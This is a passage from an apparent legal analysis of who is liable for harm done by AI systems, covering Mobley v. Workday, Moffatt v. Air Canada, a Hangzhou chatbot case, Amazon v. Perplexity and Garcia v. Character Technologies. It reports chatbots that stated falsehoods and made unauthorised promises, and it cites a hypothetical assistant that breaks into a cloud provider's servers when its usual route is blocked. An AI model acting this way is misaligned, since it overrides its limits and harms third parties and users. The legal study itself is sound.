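The sworn figure is therefore the number of applications received, not the size of the collective. It includes applications from people of every age, repeat applications by the same person, and applications to employers that never turned on the AI features.

In its brief, Workday also disputed Mobley's account of how the software works. It said customers can enable, disable or ignore features and set their own rules, such as rejecting anybody unwilling to relocate. An overnight rejection might come from one of those rules, with no AI involved. When Workday's lawyers questioned Mobley under oath, he could document or recall only 20 of the unsuccessful applications. Judge Lin declined to weigh the competing evidence so early. If Workday is right about the rules, many of the rejections could be the employers' own acts, as in the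 spreadsheet example.

### The orders and filings of 2026

Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the order of 6 March 2026 as "not much, carry on". Judge Lin confirmed that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute. She dismissed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act because the out-of-state plaintiffs had not alleged a connection with California. She also dismissed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has had cancer and has asthma. She allowed the plaintiffs to try again on both.

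Both sets of claims survived on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that Workday's connection to California was its headquarters there, from which it allegedly designs and runs the tools. Hughes now alleged that such tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave. The judge had not given permission to add a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff or a theory that Workday was liable because it uses the same procedures to hire its own staff, so she threw out both.

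The June order also states most clearly that an agent's liability does not depend on its customer's. Workday argued that it could be liable under the California statute only if its customers were. Judge Lin rejected this argument, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), in which the Supreme Court of California held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the activities that the statute regulates.

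Workday denies the claims. It told HR Dive that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the disparate-impact point (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*), so the Ninth Circuit may not consider the case for some time. After separate disputes over customers' data and Workday's bias tests, the plaintiffs asked to run the case as a full class action. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that Workday filed its opposition on 10 November 2026 and that the court will hear the request on 9 March 2027.

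### Chang's common-law argument and the problem of control

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the United States Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to government agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Seven months later, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination laws, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Workday argued that the cases allowing job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims based on age had depended on deference to the EEOC. The same objection might seem to threaten the agency theory, which the EEOC supported in an April 2024 brief.

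Chang answers that the agency theory never depended on the EEOC. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a term with a settled common-law meaning, courts presume Congress intended that meaning. Title VII does not define "agent", so Chang would use the definition in section 1.01. The EEOC's change of position and the end of deference do not change that definition.

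Chang's approach deals with *Loper Bright*, but it makes the question of control harder to avoid. Section 1.01 requires the principal to have a right of control, but Judge Lin did not look for one in July 2024. She asked what function the employers had delegated, and relied on the absence of tight control to distinguish *Miller*. The two approaches are compatible, because an employer can have a right of control without exercising tight control. But a court that followed Chang would need evidence on whether the employer had that right.

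Chang's solution is "functional control inversion". Normally the principal gives directions and the agent carries them out. An employer that uses opaque screening software cannot inspect its rules or supervise it as it runs, so in practice the vendor's system decides and the employer follows. Chang argues that the employer still has a right of control, because it can end the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual decisions. The comments to section 1.01 support this argument to some extent, since a right of control counts even if it is not used.

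But almost every software customer has these powers. The employer with the spreadsheet can stop using it, change its formulas, and check or ignore its results. That employer has more control over the spreadsheet than a Workday customer has over a scoring model. If such powers were enough to establish control, the requirement would exclude hardly any software supplier. They are also mostly powers over a product rather than over Workday's staff. Workday says that it helps with setup and technical faults but that customers otherwise run the software themselves, which would leave little of Workday's own work for them to direct.

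Workday differs from the spreadsheet's maker because employers allegedly delegated a function to it. That delegation is evidence that Workday acts on their behalf, but control is a separate element of common-law agency. Chang's case would be stronger if the contracts obliged Workday's staff to retrain a scoring model or reassess a batch of applicants on a customer's instructions. A court could also read "any agent" in these statutes more broadly than the common-law term and hold that delegation is enough. It would then not need to find control, but it could no longer rely on the common-law meaning to answer *Loper Bright* and would have to justify the broader reading from the statutes' wording and purpose.

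California has avoided the problem in its own law. Its October 2025 regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act treat anyone who carries out a traditional employer's function for an employer as its agent, even if the link between them is indirect. The definition expressly covers decisions made through an automated system and does not mention control. The regulations and the plaintiffs' latest complaint both came after Judge Lin's July 2024 order, so they are not very independent of her reasoning, although Chang treats all three as independent sources that reach the same conclusion.

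### Who holds the decision

Chang distinguishes agents from suppliers of tools by asking who holds "decisional weight", the practical power to decide. A vendor has a great deal of it if its software rejects people before anyone at the employer sees their applications, whereas the supplier of a plain database has none.

Recommendations are harder to classify. Chang considers the vendor an agent if recruiters almost always follow its software's advice, even though they are free to reject it. At the start of a case, a claimant could point to advertisements promising that recruiters will spend less time on screening, or to figures showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

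Under this test, a vendor could be the agent of one customer but not of another with the same software and contract, if their recruiters behaved differently. It could also become an agent without agreeing to anything new, if recruiters stopped checking its scores. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of agency that requires both sides to assent. Recruiters' habits are better evidence of whether a score caused a rejection than of what the two companies agreed. Judge Lin's collective includes applicants regardless of how much weight employers gave the recommendations. However, she was deciding whether the age claims could proceed together, not whether each customer had made Workday its agent.

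Chang uses *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, to illustrate a limit of the theory. Eightfold's software recommends candidates for a recruiter to review. The plaintiffs sued under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a California statute on consumer reports, and did not allege agency under Title VII. Chang connects that choice with Eightfold's smaller role in the decision. But lawyers choose claims for many reasons, so leaving agency out of the complaint does not establish that Eightfold is not an agent.

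OpenAI looks less like an agent in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case about false statements by ChatGPT. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. The journalist who had prompted the chatbot realised within about an hour and a half that its output was false. Chang reasons that the journalist chose the prompt and judged the answer, and so delegated no decision to OpenAI. That plausibly explains why OpenAI was not an agent, but the case was about defamation and only illustrates Chang's test.

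The agency theory does not cover publishers of open-weight models. If an employer builds its own screening tool on such a model, applicants can still sue the employer, but they have no vendor to sue as the employer's agent, even if the disparity began in the model's original training.

### The developer of a model inside the vendor's product

A screening vendor may use a model it did not train, for example by sending each CV to a foundation model through an API and asking for a mark out of ten. The comparison with a spreadsheet does little to help the model's developer, because the model's answer may determine who gets an interview. Chang reads the HiredScore order as making membership of the collective depend on what the software does in the hiring process, not on whose code or brand it uses.

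But Workday owned HiredScore, so the judge did not have to consider a separate company further upstream. Her July 2024 test also requires the employer to have delegated the function to the alleged agent. In the example, the employer delegated screening to the vendor. The vendor then bought a general service from the developer, wrote the prompt and decided what score an applicant needed. The developer could be a subagent if it had agreed to perform part of the screening for the employers, but ordinary API terms would rarely show such an agreement.

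A developer could count as an employer's agent if it sold a ready-made service for scoring job applicants, adapted it for particular employers and accepted their instructions about whom to favour, because it would then be doing much the same work as the vendor. California's regulations may also reach further than the federal statutes, because they cover those who act for an employer "indirectly". Even so, it would be a stretch to say that a developer acts on behalf of an employer it has never heard of whenever it answers a vendor's request.

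*Mobley* may raise a version of this question. Workday's lawyer told the court, without offering evidence, that one of the disputed tools, Workday Assessment Connector, only links employers to other companies' AI features. If so, those companies might be the employers' agents, since the employers choose them directly. Workday's role in those assessments would then look more like the email provider's.

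### When a vendor wants to count as part of its customer

A vendor has strong reason to deny that it is an agent in a hiring case, but in a privacy case it may want to be as closely identified with its customer as possible. California's wiretapping statute forbids outsiders to listen in on a conversation without the participants' consent, but a participant does not violate it by listening to its own conversation. Vendors whose software handles a business's calls and chats therefore argue that they are merely an extension of that business.

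A federal judge accepted this argument in *Graham v. Noom* (2021), about software that recorded what visitors did on a website. The judge compared the vendor to the maker of a tape recorder. Judge Lin took a different approach in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), in which people who had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google over the AI customer-service software those companies used. She asked whether Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. The plaintiffs alleged that it could use them to improve its AI models, which was enough for the case to continue, whether or not Google had done so.

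A vendor that counts as an extension of a business is not necessarily its agent, because an agent owes a duty of loyalty and a tool such as a tape recorder does not. But the same evidence may be relevant to both questions. A contract that allows a vendor to use recordings only for the customer, and only on the customer's instructions, supports the argument that the vendor is an extension, and in a discrimination case it could help show that the vendor acts on the customer's behalf and under its control. If the booking assistant's platform vendor instead kept the right to train its own models on travellers' conversations, it would look more like an independent business, but it would be easier to sue for wiretapping.

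## When a deployer answers for what its AI system or vendor does

Derek Mobley sued a vendor but not the employers. Most injured people would start with the deployer, because they dealt with it and often can't name any other company. A customer whose booking the assistant cancelled could argue that the assistant's actions count as the travel company's own, and also that the platform vendor was careless and the travel company must pay for it. Courts outside China have mostly been receptive to the first kind of argument. Making a business pay for its supplier's wrongs is much harder.

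### Authority and ratification when the actor is software

The rules on authority do not literally apply to software, because software has no reasonable beliefs about what a principal wants. Access Partnership's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, considers agency law of limited use for AI agents because they are not legal persons.

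Lawyers still borrow the categories to focus on what the deployer allowed and what outsiders saw. The American law firm FKKS suggests that settings and permission toggles could be evidence of express authority, and that a user who repeatedly lets an AI agent perform a type of task may have given it implied authority. On this view, the travel company expressly authorised changes to reservations when it connected the assistant to the live system. If its managers also watched the assistant waive change fees for six months and did nothing, they would struggle to argue that it had no authority to do so.

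A company that puts an assistant on its own website under the heading "Manage my booking" gives it something like apparent authority, because customers can reasonably believe that the assistant may manage bookings. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, argues that a business should stand behind what its chatbot tells customers. It cites an unverified, anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 about an AI chat assistant that offered 80 per cent off to a customer, who then placed an order of more than £8,000. The account illustrates how hard it can be to decide whether a customer's belief was reasonable. A customer offered 10 per cent off has little reason to doubt the offer, but a court might well think that a customer offered 80 per cent off should have checked, especially if it took an hour of coaxing to get the offer.

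Under section 4.01, a principal that later accepts an unauthorised act done on its behalf ratifies it, and is treated as if it had authorised the act from the start. If the assistant sells a non-refundable room as refundable, and the travel company keeps the customer's money after an employee reads the conversation, the company cannot later refuse a refund on the ground that the assistant had no permission to change the terms. The company must know the important facts, so it does not ratify a sale merely because its payment system automatically collected the money. But a company that had good reason to investigate and chose not to may still have ratified the sale.

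### Software as the deployer's own instrument

Courts can avoid the problem of authority by treating software as its user's instrument, as the comment to section 1.04 does. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), the Tenth Circuit held an insurer to a lapsed car insurance policy that its computer had reinstated. The judges reasoned that a computer follows the information and directions people give it, so the mistake was the insurer's. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two companies' programs can make a contract even if no person reviewed it. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

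That reasoning fits pre-programmed software better than it fits a language model, because nobody at the deployer chose the model's exact words. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step beyond the older law on pre-programmed tools.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the site, which said that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought one-way tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

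In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour on a small claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and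 fees.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended the case badly, without telling the tribunal how the chatbot worked or producing the contract terms it relied on. Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have given scripted answers. The tribunal also found Air Canada careless without examining how it had tested the chatbot, and a company with good testing records might do better on that point.

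Air Canada would probably have gained little by persuading the tribunal that the chatbot was its agent. Under section 7.08 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for misstatements its agent makes to customers with apparent authority, and other common-law countries have similar rules. The argument could have succeeded only if the chatbot alone had been responsible for its statements. A California statute, AB 316, has since ruled out a version of that defence by stopping companies from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy.

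### The chatbot that promised compensation

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China refused to hold a company to its chatbot's promise. According to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a newspaper report on the case (Song and Wu, 2026), in June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The answer contained false information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

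The court gave four reasons for deciding that the promise did not bind the company:

1. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be the company's messenger, agent or representative.
2. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intentions.
3. Neither common understanding nor business custom made it reasonable for Liang to rely on a randomly generated promise.
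4. The company had never shown outwardly that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

The fact that an AI system is not a legal person does not by itself decide whether its deployer is responsible. A railway has to honour the tickets its machines sell, even though a ticket machine is not a legal person either. The Hangzhou case differs because the company did not use its chatbot to offer compensation, whereas the railway uses its machines to sell tickets.

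Liang also lost his claim that the false information had wronged him. The court required proof of fault, and the company had displayed prominent warnings that its output might be inaccurate. It had also used common industry techniques to improve accuracy, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults documents before it answers. Liang had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or lost any money. Neither side appealed. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers, the court ruled in December 2025 and had not published the full judgment by February 2026. These details therefore come from the court's public summary.

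Much of the difference from *Moffatt* comes from the facts. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question about the airline's own fares, which customers would expect it to get right. The Hangzhou chatbot discussed a university that its provider did not run, then offered money that no customer would expect from such a service. The booking assistant is closer to Air Canada's chatbot. The travel company uses it to make and change bookings, so the company would struggle to argue that it had never shown any willingness to be bound by a booking or cancellation. The company could make that argument more easily about a promise to pay a customer 100,000 yuan.

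Warnings about AI errors matter more in a claim by a user than in a claim by someone the output describes. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) discusses a German case in which Google's AI-generated search summaries falsely described two publishers as scams. The court held Google liable even though the page warned users that AI can make mistakes. Google planned to appeal. A warning may persuade someone searching for a publisher to check the answer, but it does not repair the publisher's reputation with those who believe the summary. A Hamburg court also held an operator liable for its chatbot's false statement that a German association had received government funding (*German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, OECD, 2026).

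### AI agents that buy things

When an AI agent shops on another company's website, a court must decide whether the user or the software's supplier is acting. The Ninth Circuit considered this in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and buy goods at the user's direction. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a trial judge granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending the outcome of the case) against Perplexity.

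The appeal court set that order aside on 4 August 2026. The judges held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The users were the ones accessing Amazon, through their own computers, so Amazon was unlikely to prove its case against Perplexity. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

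By analogy, the travel company would be the user when its assistant enters a hotel's reservation system, and the platform vendor would be in Perplexity's position. But the vendor runs the model on its own servers, so it plays a more active part in each cancellation than Perplexity does in a purchase. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what suppliers do to help their users. He suggests that at some undefined point, the law would treat the supplier as the one acting.

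The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. It noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. A user whose AI agent breaks those terms may therefore face a claim even though the supplier does not.

The case did not decide whether a user accepts a seller's terms when an AI agent clicks "I agree". An article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, raises the question of whether the user would accept through that click or through the earlier decision to set up the agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act suggests that a purchase can bind the user either way. It is less certain that the user also agreed to an arbitration clause that only the software had processed, because courts usually ask whether a customer had reasonable notice of such terms.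 FKKS considers the question unsettled.

Even if an AI agent is the user's tool, the user is not automatically liable for everything it does. In a hypothetical example from the Singapore paper, a personal assistant told to sign its user up for a class at midnight finds the usual route blocked and breaks into a cloud provider's servers. To win a negligence claim against the user, the provider would have to show that the user was careless and that harm of this kind was foreseeable. According to Access Partnership, the paper says claimants are likely to have serious practical difficulty proving this.

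### When the vendor is at fault

Suppose the vendor's engineers release an untested update, and the harness starts repeating cancellation commands. The travel company did not write the update and could not have stopped it. Under Section 409 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, another American Law Institute summary, someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for physical harm the contractor causes. The usual justification is that the contractor decides how to do the work, so it can best prevent accidents, insure against them and include the cost in its price.

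Proving that the vendor was the travel company's agent would not necessarily change this, because few vendors are controlled closely enough to count as employees. A principal may still be liable for a tort it authorised, or for misstatements the agent made with apparent authority.

The general rule has many exceptions. The Supreme Court of Minnesota said in 1937 that the rule had become important mainly as a preamble to a list of its exceptions. Three exceptions are particularly relevant to deployers.

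A hirer that carelessly chooses a contractor is directly liable, because its own conduct is at fault. The customers would have to show that a reasonable travel company would have discovered that the vendor was unfit for the job, and that this unfitness caused the cancellations. They would have a fair case if two other travel companies had publicly complained of repeated cancellations before the purchase, but a poor one if the vendor had kept the fault secret. FKKS expects courts to consider testing, monitoring and human oversight as well as care in selecting a vendor. A deployer that chose a good vendor could still be negligent if it ignored a week of complaints.

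Some duties are non-delegable: a company can pay someone else to perform them but remains liable if that person performs them badly. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them carelessly. The driver had no reason to suspect a problem, but the Supreme Court of California held her liable for the collision because the duty to maintain safe brakes was non-delegable. Courts decide which duties are non-delegable mainly based on the danger involved, the relationship between the parties and the wording of any relevant statute. An employer that uses a vendor such as Workday to screen job applicants, for example, cannot delegate its own duty not to discriminate. Keeping hotel bookings accurate involves much less danger than driving, so a court would be less likely to create a non-delegable tort duty for it.

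Apparent agency protects people who reasonably believe that they are dealing with the hirer itself. Courts often apply it to hospitals, where an emergency patient may not know that the doctor is an independent contractor. The travel company's customers see its name and logo on the assistant and may never have heard of the vendor. If they relied on the travel company's care and skill, they could argue that the company should be liable for the vendor's negligence as if the vendor's engineers were its own employees. A small "powered by" notice might weaken that argument, but many customers would not realize from it that another company was handling their bookings.

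These exceptions developed mostly in cases about injury and property damage, and the customers have lost only money. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, so apparent agency would be more useful to a patient injured by a hospital's AI system than to a traveller who had to pay for another hotel.

### What the travel company's customers can recover

The hotels that received the cancellations can probably treat them as genuine. The travel company connected the assistant to the reservation system, and a hotel would normally have no reason to think a cancellation sent through the usual channel was a mistake. If 300 cancellations arrived within a minute, it might have reason to question them. Otherwise the hotels may keep whatever payments their terms allow, and the customers have to recover the money elsewhere.

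The customers' best claim is against the travel company for breach of contract. If the company promised to reserve a room and keep it reserved, it broke that promise when the assistant cancelled. A company is usually liable for breaking such a promise even if it was not at fault, and it still owes its customers everything it promised when it gives part of the work to a supplier. The customers would therefore not need to know which company's mistake caused the cancellations. They could claim both parts of the $1 million, because forfeited payments and the extra cost of replacement rooms are foreseeable results of losing a room.

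The travel company's terms could reduce that claim by capping its liability, or by stating that it only arranges contracts between travellers and hotels and does not itself promise the rooms. In the second case, customers would have to show that the cancellations broke a narrower promise, perhaps to arrange and manage bookings with reasonable care.

Under a promise of that kind, the cause of the cancellations matters. The travel company would have little defence if it had told the assistant to "clear unconfirmed bookings" and let it act without checks. If the cause was a rare fault in the foundation model, the customers would need evidence that reasonable testing or monitoring would have caught it. A traveller might instead have a claim like Moffatt's if the assistant wrongly told her that her room was gone and she paid for another, because she relied on false information from the company's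 own website.

None of these claims gives the customers a judgment against the platform vendor, the fine-tuner or the model developer. Even apparent agency would only make the travel company pay for the vendor's negligence. If the travel company has only $200,000 left when the claims arrive, the customers will be $800,000 short unless they have their own claim against an upstream company.

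## How model developers can be held liable without an agency relationship

The travel company's customers could sue the model developer without proving that any company was another's agent. They would have to show that the developer itself committed a tort, and a negligence claim would probably fail because they lost only money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money because it relied on a careless audit of a borrower's accounts. New York's highest court rejected its negligence claim against the accountants, with whom it had no contract or other special relationship. Product liability does not cover the customers' loss, since it is limited to harm to people and property.

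A physical injury makes the developer much easier to sue. Suppose the same vendor sells a version of its assistant to a hospital to arrange patient transport. The foundation model misreads a date, the assistant cancels a dialysis patient's ride, and the patient becomes seriously ill. A lawyer would probably start with negligence, then consider claims for a defective product or component, failure to warn, and aiding another company's wrongdoing.

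### Negligence in training or release

To win in negligence, the patient must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis of developers' liability. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them already, and it also covers careless conduct that involves no sale, such as storing a model's weights where a thief can copy them.

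A developer's duty of care is usually easy to establish when someone has suffered a physical injury. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. The duty extends to everyone the developer could foreseeably injure, including people who are not its customers and have never used the model.

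Judges can still rule that no duty exists in a whole class of cases. Car dealers, for example, need not check that their customers have driving licences, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly. Courts make these exceptions when they think the threat of lawsuits would harm ordinary business too much. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued for a similar exemption, with liability only for specific applications and not for the underlying models. Ramakrishnan considers a complete exemption indefensible but accepts that courts may have to limit the duty where misuse is hard to foresee or insure against.

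When a third party misuses a model, the developer can argue that the third party's decision caused the harm, rather than its own conduct. The argument fails if the risk of such misuse is what made the developer's conduct careless. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida held that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A developer that released a model despite evidence that it could help novices make biological weapons would be in a similar position. The case for liability is weaker when a model teaches ordinary skills. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet. The theft would not have happened without the model, but he finds it implausible that this alone should make the developer liable.

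Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done, so the evidence is mostly about testing, safeguards and monitoring. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the estate of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week so that it could release its GPT-4o model a day before a Google launch. OpenAI says the model passed thorough tests, including tests related to users' mental health.

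Claimants may struggle to find an expert who can interpret this kind of evidence, because many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and rely on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the claimant could take the case to a jury without any other proof of negligence. Courts already permit a similar inference, known as *res ipsa loquitur*, for accidents that do not normally happen without negligence. The rule applies less clearly to a misread date, because even a carefully tested model will make occasional mistakes.

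The patient must also show that more testing would probably have prevented her injury, perhaps because the developer would have found and corrected the error that made its model misread a date. Nobody can settle this by tracing the mistake through billions of weights, but courts often relax the requirement when the negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an excessive dose of a prescribed drug, a federal appeals court said that if conduct is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. That would help the patient if any sensible test would have included common date formats, though she would still need evidence that the fault lay in the model and not in the vendor's harness.

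### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Ramakrishnan criticises, argues that developers of advanced models will too often escape liability under negligence. A court hearing a negligence claim looks for a precaution that the developer should have taken. If the harm came from behaviour that no one can yet predict or prevent, there may be no such precaution, in which case the victim bears the loss.

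Economists such as Steven Shavell make a broader argument for strict liability, which is that it gives people a reason to consider whether to do something risky, as well as how carefully to do it. A careful driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier exposes more pedestrians to danger, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the detour negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for any accident on the way, and so would have a reason to consider whether the view was worth the risk. A developer would have the same reason to consider whether to release a model. Strict liability has also been defended as fair. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge said that people who profit from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and should stop using it if the profits will not cover that damage.

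Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that releasing a model can itself be negligent if it carries a serious risk that nobody knows how to control. Pennsylvania's highest court has taken a similar view of selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. A developer that told a jury it had no means of preventing the harm would risk punitive damages. This reply is convincing where the developer knew the risk was large. It is less convincing where the developer reasonably but wrongly believed the risk was small, because the victim would then recover under strict liability but not in negligence.

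Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring to society. If they had to pay for all the harm, they would withhold useful help. For example, a developer that is liable whenever someone uses information about a common medicine's safe dose for self-harm will train its model to refuse such questions far too often. Shavell and Weil would subsidise beneficial uses to address this. Ramakrishnan points out that even a heavily subsidised developer would still do better by refusing the dosage question, and he doubts that any government could run a subsidy precise enough to change this.

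He also argues that strict liability works badly when the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns. In his example, a developer has assets of $5 billion and its model could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose between three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining chance of the harm | Developer's expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million |
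| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million |

The last column, which is not in his example, is the chance of harm multiplied by $5 billion, the most the developer can lose. Under strict liability, moving from the basic to the advanced programme costs $40 million but reduces the developer's expected liability by only $25 million. Under negligence, if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the same $40 million removes the whole $50 million of expected liability, so the developer should pay for it.

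Ramakrishnan believes that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme, but by his own figures the incentive is too weak. That programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and saves the developer at most $50 million, although it would spare other people $1.8 billion in expected harm. Negligence works better in this example, but neither rule is enough when a company can cause far more damage than it can pay for.

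American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil would extend it to certain AI models. Courts have generally applied the rule to those who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them. The current Restatement also excludes activities in common usage, so Weil's argument will become harder to make as more companies develop equally dangerous models. The rule also would not help the dialysis patient, because reading dates is not abnormally dangerous.

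Other scholars would make developers vicariously liable for a model's "torts", as if the model were an employee. This could help people who lose only money, for example when a model defrauds them. But a downloaded model no longer acts for its developer. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that gives a young person job training and is not responsible for what he does at work years later. Ramakrishnan would instead extend negligence, so that developers had to take care not to release models that behave in ways that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did the same. A more limited form of that duty could also apply to data suppliers and testing firms. The duty would do little for the travellers, since cancelling a booking by mistake is not fraud.

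### Defective products and components

Product liability law holds commercial sellers liable for injuries caused by defects in their products, in some cases without proof of negligence. Depending on the state, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits or if the product is less safe than consumers expect. American courts disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers it.

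The most important American ruling on a foundation model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on the Character A.I. app. She sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. At that stage she had to assume the allegations were true, as in the early *Mobley* rulings.

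The judge held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech, which she was "not prepared" to accept at such an early stage. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls her refusal plainly wrong. He also thinks the distinction between design and ideas fails because nobody can describe an app's defects without discussing what the app does. An appeal court could well agree with him on either point, and both would matter to every developer of a language model.

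Google did not make or distribute the app, so the claims against it are the most relevant to upstream companies. Those claims relied on the ordinary rule for component makers. A maker is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially participates in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. A company that only sells a non-defective part is usually not liable. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the Supreme Court of California refused to hold such a company liable, partly because it could hardly insure against the hidden hazards of every product that might be used with its own.

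Garcia alleged a close connection between Google and the app. The founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021, Google refused to release the model, citing its own safety and fairness policies, and the founders then left and started Character Technologies. According to the complaint, the model underlying the app was "invented and initially built at Google", and Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to it. Garcia said the product would not have existed without the cloud computing and specialised chips that Google also supplied from May 2023.

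Judge Conway said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used similar technology that Google had made public. Google's alleged contributions went further, and its computing services supported the claim that it had taken a substantial part in integrating the model. The alleged defect was that the integrated model imitated a person so closely that a child attached too much meaning to its words.

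The computing services seem the weaker part of this reasoning. Any large model needs chips and servers, but supplying them does not show who decided that the characters should insist they were real people. The judge cited an earlier case in which a supplier had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and even that did not count as substantial participation in integrating the seats into the car.

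Goldman fears that after *Garcia*, any company that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for any harm the resulting products cause, and that developers would respond by offering only their own products. The component rule is narrower, but his concern has some basis because a developer can be liable for a defective model even if it had no part in the integration. The dialysis patient could argue this if the model regularly misreads a common date format. If the model is not defective, she would need to show something more, such as that the developer's engineers helped connect it to the hospital's transport system in a way that made the whole system unsafe.

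People injured by someone else's misuse of a model have a further problem, because product liability developed mainly to protect consumers. Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, in which the bombers used fertiliser as an explosive, sued a fertiliser manufacturer. The Tenth Circuit rejected their design claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Victims of model misuse may face the same difficulty, since a model that helps a criminal may be doing what its user wants.

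Character Technologies and Google had agreed by January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no court decided whether the allegations against Google were true.

### Failure to warn

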